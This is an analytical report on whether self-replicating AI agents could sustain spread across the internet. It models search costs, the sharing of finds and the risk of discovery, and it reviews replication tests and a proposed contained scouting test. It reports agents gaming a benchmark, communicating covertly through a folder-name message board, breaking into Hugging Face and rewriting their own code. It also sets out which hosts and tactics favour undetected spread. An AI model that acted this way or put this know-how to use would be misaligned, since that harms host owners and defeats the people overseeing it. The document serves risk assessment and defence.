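If 1% of hosts are permissive, collecting 100 examples of permissive hosts takes about 10,000 probes. If each probe carries a 1% risk of discovery, defenders remove about 100 copies during the search. Even with no risk of discovery, the probes would use the entire lifetime effort of 167 copies. A line of copies with an R of 0.5 finds one permissive host on average before it dies out, so collecting 100 examples would take about 100 such lines.

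Learning is harder still if probes can't show for certain what a host is like, because a copy can then find out only by placing another copy there and seeing how long it lasts. With the error rates above, getting 100 successes would take about 12,500 probes and 1,340 placements, or around 650 lifetimes of effort. The copies would also learn nothing about the permissive hosts they rejected, so they could keep rejecting such hosts.

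Coarse lessons take much less searching to learn. After only ten finds, or about 1,000 random probes, the best of the ten groups would be clearly in the lead about 95% of the time. Knowing which group is best is enough to raise R from 0.5 to 1.57. Herley's circle is therefore a good argument against copies learning to recognise subtle signs from scratch, but a weak argument against their learning that a certain kind of network is badly looked after.

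But a copy makes an average of only 0.5 finds in its lifetime, so ten finds would have to come from about 20 copies that compare results.

### When one find serves several copies

Passing on a find does little good if it has room for just one copy. Some finds have room for more, such as a forgotten account that can start several servers. If each find allows m placements, the search formula becomes

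R = m·d·B_P/(1 + m·k·d).

If each find has room for four placements, R in the example rises from 0.5 to 1.33, the same as if permissive hosts were four times as common. R reaches 1 when finds have room for an average of two and a half placements.

A copy could use all four places itself, but it may be removed before it finishes. Four placements take 80 units, and a copy that has just found the places has 60 units left on average. If it tells other copies, they can use any places that remain after it is removed.

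When new copies arrive in batches, a line of copies is more likely to die out than the average number of new copies suggests. If every find leads to exactly four placements, a single copy's line dies out about 89% of the time, compared with 75% if copies with the same R placed new ones one at a time. This is because most copies still find nothing. The four copies may also share one owner, who can remove them all by closing one account.

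Copies could also share records of failed attempts, so that they don't probe the same strict hosts again. This saves few probes until copies have tried much of the pool of hosts within reach.

### A population that grows only when it is large

Sharing can also make each attempt's chance of success depend on the number of agents. In Crawley and Tanaka's model of this case, published in October 2026, a population of N agents makes one joint attempt at a time to add more agents. Each attempt succeeds with probability p(N), and a success adds κ agents for every existing one. The population loses a fraction μ of its members during each attempt, so it grows if κ·p(N) is greater than μ.

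They derive p(N) by treating the attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. Going one level deeper resolves a fixed fraction of the cases that are still failing, but multiplies the work. If agents divide the tree between them and pool what they learn, useful work grows in proportion to their number. The chance of failure then falls as a power of the population:

1 − p(N) = (1 − p(N₀))·(N/N₀)^(−β),

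where N₀ is the size of a tested population and β measures the gain from collaboration.

In the main illustration, the 16 tested agents succeed 10% of the time, the population needs a 20% success rate to break even, and β is 0.035. A population of 16 shrinks, but a population of more than about 463 of the same agents grows.

In the terms used here, R is κ·p(N)/μ, which is 0.5 for 16 agents and reaches 1 at 463. R rises slowly with the number of agents because each doubling of the population removes about 2.4% of the remaining failures. With 10,000 agents, R would be about 1.4. Crawley and Tanaka chose a small test population because OpenAI's published multi-agent results on cybersecurity tasks stop at 16 agents, although OpenAI has run about 10,000 at once on a mathematics problem.

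The threshold depends heavily on β, for which there is little data. Crawley and Tanaka fitted it to OpenAI's results for 1, 4 and 16 agents, so each curve had only three points. On a test of writing working exploits for known flaws, the fitted values ran from 0.025 to 0.069, which in the illustration give thresholds from about 1,800 agents down to about 90. On a test of difficult web searches, the values ran from 0.113 to 0.328, giving thresholds from about 45 down to 23. Teams may therefore help more with finding things than with breaking in, but neither test involved setting up further agents, and Crawley and Tanaka present the fits only as a consistency check.

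The model's results depend heavily on two assumptions. One is that suitable resources never become scarce, so a single success lets every agent add others, however many agents there are. A stolen credential with no spending limit might fit this assumption for a while, but a server with room for ten copies would not. If each success made room for only a fixed number of copies, gains per agent would fall as the population grew, and large populations would do worse than small ones.

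The other assumption is that the fraction lost stays constant. Crawley and Tanaka say that losses could rise with size if larger populations attract more attention, but they don't calculate the effect, which is large. With the numbers in their illustration, if each tenfold increase in population raised the fraction lost by more than about 15%, the population would shrink at every size and there would be no threshold. Since more agents make more probes and send more messages, a 15% increase seems easy to reach, at least where somebody is watching.

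They do test some limits on collaboration. If a shared channel becomes a bottleneck and useful work levels off at a scale of about 1,500 agents, the threshold rises to about 550, and no population grows if β is below about 0.026. If crowding instead reduces useful work beyond 1,500 agents, only populations between about 761 and 2,610 grow.

The model is therefore weak evidence that a threshold exists for current agents, and better evidence that tests on a few agents can miss one. A developer may launch thousands of agents on the first day, so a population could start above the threshold rather than grow past it. Crawley and Tanaka recommend raising the number of agents gradually in controlled settings, measuring how success changes, and repeating the tests for each new generation of models.

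### What OpenAI's agents shared in July 2026

The best-documented case of agents pooling what they found was an accident. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report about the break-in on 26 August, the same day that METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared. METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research had spent six days at OpenAI with access to about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' messages.

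Each agent was supposed to work alone on a task from ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can exploit known software flaws. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved, some of which are probably impossible. Agents stuck on the unsolved tasks looked for ways to cheat. On 8 July, one of them started leaving notes in the names of folders on an internal server for software packages, and others soon found them. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used this message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

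The agents shared credentials, tools, research notes and requests for help. On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed online and posted them. The next day, the same agent discovered how to make Hugging Face's servers disclose data. Another agent reproduced the method and posted it, and hundreds stopped what they were doing to join in. About 700 agents eventually took part. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 production machines and went from controlling one machine to having administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

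OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier. Agents in training had been leaving each other notes on the package server since May. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the server as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 4 July the agents' heavy traffic made the server unavailable. Investigators then discovered that agents had gained administrator access, and OpenAI switched to a fresh server, which wiped the messages. The new board appeared two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed and failed to act on several warning signs.

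Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself, cut the agents off on 13 July and announced the breach on 16 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), it knew at that point that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but not which model. On 19 July OpenAI received a separate alert about unusual activity on its own systems. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the breach.

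The agents needed little scanning to choose a target, which is the most worrying feature for anyone estimating search costs. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold material related to their tasks and went looking there. One agent's discovery then saved hundreds of others from making their own. If a single find gave copies access to 41 suitable hosts, the smallest permissive share that sustains spread in the example would fall from 2.5% to about 0.06%. The Hugging Face machines would have been poor long-term hosts, though, because the company shut the agents out within about two days.

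METR also describes agents that volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own tasks, because the results would help the other agents. Some acted as recruiters and looked for agents with little of their budget left. The formulas above treat every discovery as the loss of an average copy's remaining lifetime. If copies that are about to end anyway do the exploring, the lineage loses less than that with each discovery.

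Training had given the main model some of the successes that Herley's attacker has to pay for. OpenAI found that unauthorised probing of the surrounding systems became more common over one of the training runs behind the model. When probing solved a task, the model received a reward, which reinforced the habit. An agent could therefore start with skills learned over a very large number of training attempts, where failure doesn't remove any copies.

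However, the incident is not an example of spread, because OpenAI launched all of these agents and they were looking for clues about how the test was scored, not for places to run. Under Crawley and Tanaka's wider definition, which counts recruiting agents that are already running, the group did grow, from 53 agents that had posted within three hours of the first message to 76 within six. But it could not grow beyond the number of agents OpenAI had started. Many of them had budgets far larger than OpenAI's products allow, and nobody removed them for days. Copies with a budget of 60 units and defenders watching for them would have faced much harder conditions. The permissive share also can't be calculated from the counts of messages and actions, because that would require knowing how many places the agents tried without success.

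Nor is it clear how much the collaboration achieved. METR thought the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached even with a very long run. It also found duplicated work, false alarms and agents overwriting each other's files, and it could not tell how much of the coordination helped. (METR had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, which it considered often unreliable.)

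A shared channel can spread errors as widely as discoveries, and the agents' main project rested on a mistake. Within hours they had worked out how to generate correct answers to any task, but they didn't submit them because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any obtained by cheating. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to defeat this check, which OpenAI had never switched on, and the attack on Hugging Face was part of that effort.

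### What sharing gives away

Messages leave traces, and they connect copies that defenders would otherwise have to find one by one. Let c be the extra risk per probe that communication leads to a copy's removal. With room for m placements per find,

R = m·d/[(1 + m·k·d)/B_P + h + c].

In the example with four placements per find, a find takes 100 probes. In that time, the population gains four copies and loses three to ordinary removal. R therefore falls to 1 if sharing leads to the loss of one more copy per find, which makes c equal to 1%. Sharing would have to lead to the loss of five more copies per find before copies did better by keeping their finds to themselves. If ordinary probing already carries a 1% risk of discovery, R is exactly 1 with sharing and 0.33 without it, so any added risk from communication stops the spread.

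On these numbers, sharing nearly always raises R. The greater danger to the copies is that one discovery exposes all of them. If h_all is again the chance that a probe exposes the whole lineage, copies place at most m·d/h_all new copies on average before that happens. Suppose h_all is 0.01% for copies that never communicate. The limit is then 100 copies, which hardly matters because a line with an R of 0.5 dies out long before reaching it. If sharing quadruples the finds but makes exposure of the whole group ten times as likely, the limit drops to 40. R is then above 1, but defenders will probably discover the whole group before it gets very large.

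How many other copies a captured copy exposes depends on the information it holds about them. In *Characterizing Internet Worm Infection Structure*, Wang, Chen and Chen (2010) studied the tree formed by linking each infected machine to the one that infected it and to those it infected. On average, half of the machines infect no others, while a few infect many. In simulations, examining a random 3.125% of the infected machines exposed 9.1% of them, while examining the 3.125% that had directly infected the most others exposed 22.4%. Defenders would have to know which machines those were, and a worm could make the method less effective by limiting how many others each machine infects.

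A shared message board reveals far more than a record of which copy made which. To find the agents involved in July, OpenAI searched its transcripts for the board's address and found 1,196 transcripts that contained it. METR estimated that these and the other transcripts it received accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. But OpenAI could run this search only because it had recorded everything its agents did.

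Copies that rely on a shared find also lose it together. When Hugging Face replaced its credentials on 13 July, agents that had relied on them lost access at about the same time, and one posted a notice that a shared token had stopped working. Similarly, if one copy mistook a decoy for a permissive host and announced it, the decoy might catch many copies instead of one. After a case of mistaken identity on 13 July, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically, but a signature only confirms who sent a message, not whether the find is genuine.

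Information that copies share can remain after the copies are gone. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model came across key material and code that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the package server. They used it to regain administrator access without finding a new flaw. Besides removing every copy, defenders therefore have to delete what the copies stored and replace any keys the copies may have obtained.

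## What tests of AI agents show about finding hosts

The numbers in the worked example are invented, and researchers have measured only some of the quantities they stand for. In many tests over the past two years, AI agents have copied themselves or spread through a network. The results are useful for estimating how much effort it takes to set up a copy, but much less useful for estimating how much it takes to find a host, because the researchers nearly always supplied the hosts.

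### Setting up a copy on a supplied host

The early tests left out most of the difficulty. Researchers at Fudan University gave agents the necessary tools and told them to copy themselves. According to BGR's *AI can now replicate itself*, the agents produced working replicas in five of ten trials with one AI model and nine of ten with another.

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, the security lab Palisade Research also required each agent to break into a vulnerable web server before moving a model there and starting it.

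| Model | Working replica, excluding refusals | Working replica, all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% | 29 of 40 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% | 12 of 82 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 19% | 9 of 124 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% | 16 of 59 |

The Claude and GPT agents had no access to their own weights, so they installed the larger Qwen model instead. Opus 4.6's 81% success rate therefore applies only to the first generation, because any later copying would be done by Qwen agents, which succeeded 19% of the time. Refusals made a large difference for some models, but Palisade found them inconsistent, and anyone who has a model's weights can train it not to refuse.

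These figures affect the placement cost in the worked example, which assumed that every placement succeeds. If copies search without errors and move on after one failed attempt, R is multiplied by the success rate, so it drops below 1 once more than a third of placements fail. It falls from 1.5 to about 1.2 at Opus 4.6's rate and to 0.5 at GPT-5.4's. If copies can try the same host again, R at GPT-5.4's rate is higher, at 0.75, because a second attempt doesn't require a second search.

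The targets were deliberately easy. Each had a single flaw, no defences, and stored login details that gave access to the rest of the machine. For some models, the main obstacle came after breaking in. Opus 4 took full control of the server in all 36 runs but produced a working replica in only two.

Palisade also tested whether replicas could make further copies of themselves. An agent running on Qwen3.6-27B started on a server in Canada and, from one prompt, produced three successive copies in the United States, Finland and India. This took 2 hours 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per copy. It was a single demonstration, so it gives no success rate. In separate tests with the larger Qwen model, the success rate was 19% for the first copy, 9% for the second and 6% for the third, each against different targets. Palisade measured these rates by restarting from a saved success at each stage.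 If those rates were independent, a chain of three copies without those restarts would succeed about once in 1,000 tries.

The prompt named the machine to attack at every stage, so Palisade didn't test how well AI agents find servers. It thinks finding ones that are reachable, exploitable and powerful enough is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory.

### What the simulator leaves out

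Palisade built a public simulator that extrapolates from its measured success rates and copying times. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reported that Opus produced 13,000 replicas within twelve hours in the simulator. The simulator assumes unlimited targets, and Palisade calls the result an upper limit.

A hand calculation gives roughly the same figure. If every copy makes one attempt every 45 minutes and succeeds 81% of the time, the population multiplies by 1.81 in each of 16 rounds, reaching about 13,000. The calculation leaves out search and discovery, and it assumes nobody removes copies, so R has no finite value.

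The result depends heavily on search time. If finding each target took another 45 minutes, there would be time for only eight rounds, and the population would reach about 115. If it took five and a quarter hours, there would be two rounds and about three copies. The descendants' success rate matters nearly as much. One Opus agent whose descendants succeeded at the larger Qwen model's rate of 19% would leave about 65 copies after 16 rounds.

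### A network where every host is vulnerable

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, mostly at the University of Toronto, let an agent spread through a whole network. The network had 33 virtual machines, including servers, workstations and small connected devices. The agent used an open model that fits on one large GPU, the type of processor that runs most AI models. It started with no knowledge of the network's layout or flaws.

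In 15 runs of seven days each, the agent and its copies spread to an average of 20.4 machines, over up to seven generations. They identified the planted flaw in 82% of attempts and gained full control in 44%. On the machines they controlled, they set up a working copy 88% of the time. A new copy therefore took about three attempts, which is further evidence about the value of k.

The 82% is a narrower measure than a true positive rate, because every machine had a flaw and the agent had to work out which one. The false positive rate can't be calculated, because the test included no sound machines. Agents did identify flaws that weren't there, but always on a host that was vulnerable in some other way. The machines also ran no security software to detect or stop an intruder. Guan and colleagues say they tested neither the search for sparse targets nor survival under active monitoring.

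To estimate R, an evaluator would have to follow early copies until they are removed, in a network large enough that they don't run out of hosts. Dividing the number of new copies in a family tree by the number of agents that could have made them doesn't work, because any tree that starts with one copy and then stops gives a figure just under 1, however fast it grew. In these tests, there were 20.4 new copies on average and 21.4 such agents, including the first, which gives 0.95 each.

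Growth was roughly linear at first, and the copies took about five days to reach half of the network. They drew on a shared pool of computing power outside the network, so more copies may not have had much more computing power in total. In a separate test, researchers gave an agent administrator access to machines with their own GPUs. The agent succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts to set up a complete copy, including the model, and in 30 of 32 attempts to set up a copy that relied on a model running elsewhere.

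That difference affects which machines count as permissive hosts. Small devices can extend a population's reach, but copies on them stop working if defenders remove every machine that runs the model.

Three of the machines had flaws that became public after the model's training. When given published information about these flaws, the agents took control of the machines in 41 of 67 attempts. The permissive share of hosts can therefore jump when someone discloses a common flaw and fall again as owners install the fix. Real attackers exploited one of the three flaws within ten hours of its disclosure.

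### The noise of moving a model

An agent that copies its weights to a new host has to move a lot of data. The larger Qwen model in Palisade's tests was about 119 GB, which takes more than two and a half hours to transfer over a 100-megabit connection. The Indian Express' *AI could 'self-replicate' and hijack internet, warns Anthropic* reports that sceptics think models are too big to move efficiently and couldn't get enough computing power to operate independently.

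Defenders can also notice large transfers. The discovery risk per probe, h, doesn't include this risk, which arises only when a copy tries to place another one. In the error-free search example, R falls from 1.5 to 1 if a third of transfers lead defenders to find and remove the sending copy. If they remove the new copy as well, R falls to 1 when a sixth of transfers are discovered.

Palisade replies that such transfers are routine wherever people work with AI models, and that its agents used several methods, so there was no single pattern to look for. It also cites an industry report in which the median time to detect an intrusion was ten days. At 54 minutes per copy, a copy with a ready supply of hosts could make about 270 others in that time, while a copy with free probes in the worked example could make only three.

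The ten-day figure probably overstates how long a copy would go undiscovered. It covers intrusions in general, and someone who pays for a GPU server may soon notice that it is running at full load. But even a copy that lasted one day would have time to set up about 27 more copies. On hosts like Palisade's, setup time would hardly limit the spread of copies, so the limit would have to come from the difficulty of finding such hosts and the risk of discovery.

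Palisade's researchers also expect today's barriers to weaken as agents improve, according to The Decoder. For transfers, this seems plausible mainly because capable models are getting smaller. But even a 20 GB model would stand out on an office network where nobody normally moves files that large.

### Slow copies on household devices

In October 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published tests of whether small models could spread across cheap household electronics. Nairametrics' *Anthropic warns AI could self-replicate on smart TVs, ovens within months* (2026) reports that researchers split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each. The boxes together produced 0.39 tokens (pieces of words) per second. Anthropic estimated that copies running at about 0.3 tokens per second would take one to two days to reach another host.

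At that speed, a copy can generate about 26,000 tokens a day. It can contact machines without generating any, but it needs them to judge what each machine is like. If a judgement took 500 tokens, each one would take nearly half an hour, so searching would be slow for copies on slow hardware even if it took negligible time elsewhere.

A copy that needs 15 devices has to find all of them, which would cut R from 1.5 to 0.19 if everything else in the search example stayed the same, including the effort of setting up the copy. A long lifetime might make up for this. A copy that lasted two months on devices nobody checks would have time for 30 to 60 placements, at one to two days each. Smaller models need fewer devices, and in another test a nine-billion-parameter model got itself or a similar model running on eight of nine types of hardware. But models with 30 billion parameters or fewer often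 failed to complete the whole sequence of finding a device, moving to it and starting again.

The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that GLM-5.2, which is a much larger open-weight model, and stronger models completed the task in a simplified test. GLM-5.2 reached all eight available machines in four of five trials. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026), a hostile account that quotes Anthropic's post, adds that unlocked network ports made the break-ins trivial. Anthropic called the result an "upper bound on real-world success".

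GLM-5.2 was too big for the target devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed a small Llama model on each device. Those small models were not copies in the sense used here unless they could set up others. Shutting down the server would also have stopped the spread. Anthropic's warning that a population of copies would have no central off switch applies to a future small model with GLM-5.2's abilities. Anthropic expected such a model by the end of 2026 if past trends continued.

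Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* reports another Anthropic result, in which instances of a small Qwen model read notes left by their predecessors and their success rate rose from 45% to 84% by the fifth generation. If these rates applied to placement in the search example, R would rise from 0.68 to 1.26. With even steps in between, the expected population would shrink to about half its starting size over three generations and then start to grow, which a test of a single generation would not show.

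### Renting a host and keeping it

A copy could rent a server instead of breaking into one. RepliBench, which AISI published in 2025, tests the steps of this route separately, with 86 tasks in 20 families. It uses simulated cloud providers and payment services where possible. The best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 families. This standard is lenient because, if the attempts are independent, a model can meet it with a success rate of 7% per attempt, or about one success in every 15 attempts.

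The models could start servers at a cloud provider but struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that kept running. Identity checks raise k for rented hosts, and unreliable set-ups lower B. Both results are old, and Palisade cites a later AISI report in which models' measured ability to self-replicate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, though AISI saw no model attempt it spontaneously.

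Another benchmark, *SOCK* (2025), grades models on whether they can make replicas of themselves and whether those replicas persist across different computing environments. Its five tasks run in a controlled environment, so the scores don't measure how long a copy would last on hosts with real owners.

Payment is a continuing obstacle because a copy on a rented server has to keep paying to run. Albeu's *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së*, an Albanian summary of reporting by TechCrunch, lists payment, identity checks and lasting access to servers as barriers outside the laboratory. Palisade estimates that a GPU that can run one of the smaller Qwen models costs $1 to $2 an hour, so a copy would need $24 to $48 a day for its own GPU before it could pay for a second copy.

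Agents on a platform called iLands already have to pay for their own computing. Dagens PS' *AI föder AI, medan agenter tigger pengar för "överlevnad"* reports that 173 of them had gone dormant by September 2026 after running out of money. One had spent two weeks trying to earn its first $20, which would rent such a GPU for 10 to 20 hours. The platform had more than 89,000 agents by early October, according to the company, so the 173 may have been unusually bad at earning money. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), a position paper, nevertheless describes agents that would earn money online and spend it on cloud servers for new instances.

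An agent might avoid paying for computing power by using its owner's account. Playtech's *Un AI scăpat de sub control are și el o problemă* points out that it might also take computing power without permission. *personality self replicators* describes an agent that rents a server with its owner's credentials and copies over a few small files that define its character, leaving the model's weights where they are. This makes k very small, and the new host needs no GPU. But if all the copies called a commercial model through one account, closing that account would stop them all.

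Many of these obstacles disappear inside an AI company. According to Albeu, Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told TechCrunch that unauthorised copying may be more likely in an environment already built to run powerful models. Suitable hardware is common there and somebody else pays for it, so containment would depend mainly on how quickly the company noticed the copying.

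### How common suitable hosts are

No survey has measured the permissive share. Several counts do limit it, though only loosely.

Guan and colleagues estimate from sales figures that Nvidia shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs over four years, most of them with enough memory to run their agent's model. Many of these GPUs share a machine, so there are fewer machines than GPUs. Most of the machines probably can't be reached from the open internet, and companies have good reason to monitor equipment that costs $25,000 or more per GPU.

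SentinelOne's count of 175,000 exposed servers running Ollama is closer to what matters, because those machines were reachable and already running AI models. Spread over the internet's 4.3 billion older-style addresses, they come to about one in 25,000, roughly half the density of machines vulnerable to Code Red. Even if every one of them were permissive, copies that probed addresses at random could sustain themselves only if fewer than one probe in 25,000 led to removal, by the bound d/h. (Fewer were reachable at any one time.)

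An AI agent is unlikely to search at random, however. To raise the share of permissive hosts among those it tries from one in 25,000 to the example's 5%, it would need about ten bits of information by Chen and Ji's measure. A searchable list of exposed servers might supply most of that. The permissive share therefore depends as much on how copies search as on the state of the internet, and a survey would have to specify both.

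Counts of powerful machines also leave out hosts that could run an agent but not its model. Krebs on Security's *How AI Assistants are Moving the Security Goalposts* (2026) reports that many users of OpenClaw, an AI assistant that runs on the user's own computer, had exposed its control page to the internet. According to the security tester Jamieson O'Reilly, a misconfigured page can reveal every credential the assistant uses. Some of those credentials may give access to accounts that can be used to rent servers, so each exposed assistant might lead to several hosts or none.

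### Whether any agent had to choose

None of these replication tests required an agent to tell permissive hosts from strict ones. The closest measurement is still the share of findings that were real in Lin and colleagues' university test, which isn't enough to calculate t or f.

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security evaluations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner, they could reach the internet. When their searches led to real systems, the models treated them as part of the exercise and got in with basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords.

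Claude was wrong about what kind of host it had found, but its mistake was about permission, not how long a program would last there. The incident also shows that an agent can come across weakly protected systems that no one named as targets.

Good Morning America's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations on their own* (2026) reports that none of the three organisations had noticed the intrusions. This is some evidence that the risk of discovery is low, but with only three cases, all would go unnoticed about one time in 20 even if organisations noticed 63% of such intrusions. Organisations with weak passwords may also be worse than average at detecting intruders. The value of h depends on how many hosts the models contacted along the way.

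### What researchers have and haven't measured

| Quantity | Measured | Supplied or assumed in replication tests | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive share (d) | Counts of exposed AI servers and of GPUs shipped | Every target was suitable | Share of probed hosts where a copy would last |
| Placement cost (k) | Success rates from 0% to 81%; under an hour per copy on GPU servers | Easy flaws, few or no defences | Effort on ordinary, maintained hosts |
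| True positive rate (t) | Correct flaw identified in 82% of attempts | Every host had a flaw | How often agents recognise a permissive host |
| False positive rate (f) | Share of false reports in one security test | No strict hosts to reject | The rate itself, and how often errors repeat |
| Discovery risk per probe (h) | Whether defenders noticed particular attacks | Nobody was trying to stop the agent | Removals per host contacted |
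| Lifetime effort (B_P, B_S) | Days of operation in test networks | Nobody removed the copies | Lifetimes on hosts with real owners |

The best-measured quantity is k, and agents are improving at it quickly. A forecast based only on these success rates will be too high if the limits they leave out are strong, and there is no good evidence yet of how strong those limits are.

### A contained test of scouting

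Researchers could measure t, f and h together without letting any agent replicate. They would build a sealed network of several hundred simulated hosts, most of them strict. Each host would have a simulated owner with its own habits, such as reading alerts within the hour, deleting idle accounts every Friday or never checking the host.

Before the agent started, the researchers would put a harmless marker program that could not run a model or copy itself on a duplicate of each host, and record how long the marker lasted. They would classify a host as permissive if the marker survived for a set time, regardless of how the host looked from outside. The survival times would also give a first estimate of how B_P and B_S compare.

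The agent would then explore the network and state, for each host it examined, the probability that a marker would last there. Comparing those answers with the records gives t and f at every cut-off, and so the ROC curve. During each run, real monitoring tools and a defending team would watch the network, and the run would end if they traced and removed the agent. Dividing the number of removals by the number of hosts contacted across all runs gives an estimate of h. Repeated contacts with the same host need to be counted separately, because each probe counts in the model.

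The three should be measured together because looking more carefully improves recognition but gives defenders more chances to discover the agent. In the example with t = 0.8 and f = 0.1, two independent looks give an R of 1.00 if nobody is watching. If each look carries a 1% risk of discovery, two looks give an R of 0.74, still better than the 0.66 for one look. At a 3% risk, one look is better, with an R of 0.54 against 0.50. If an evaluator took t and f from a careful agent on an unwatched network, and h from a hasty one on a watched network, the resulting R would apply to neither agent.

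The test would have to be fairly large. If f is near 10%, estimating it to within two percentage points takes about 860 strict hosts. Estimating t to within five points takes about 250 permissive hosts, or 5,000 hosts in all if 5% are permissive. If h is 1%, estimating it to within a fifth of its value takes about 10,000 contacts. Researchers could spread the sample over many runs, but the agent would probably repeat its errors on similar hosts, so the real precision would be lower. They should also vary the permissive share, because a sensible agent changes its cut-off when permissive hosts are rarer. Running a simple script on the same hosts would show how much the agent's judgement adds.

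Containment needs as much care as measurement. Guan and colleagues several times saw their agent rewrite its own code after failed attempts. They therefore enforced the network's limits from outside the virtual machines and checked results independently of the agent's logs. A scouting test should do the same, and someone should verify that the network is sealed, since the one in Anthropic's evaluation was not.

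The weakest part of the design is the simulated owners. If they are unrealistic, t and f will reflect the researchers' assumptions about neglected servers. An organisation could check this by placing authorised markers on a random sample of its own machines, without telling the staff who maintain them, and seeing which markers survive. If 15 of 300 markers lasted, the permissive share would be about 5%, with a 95% range of roughly 3% to 8%. In the worked example, the share needed to sustain spread is 2.5% with perfect recognition and 7.7% with errors, so a survey of that size might not show whether copies would die out.
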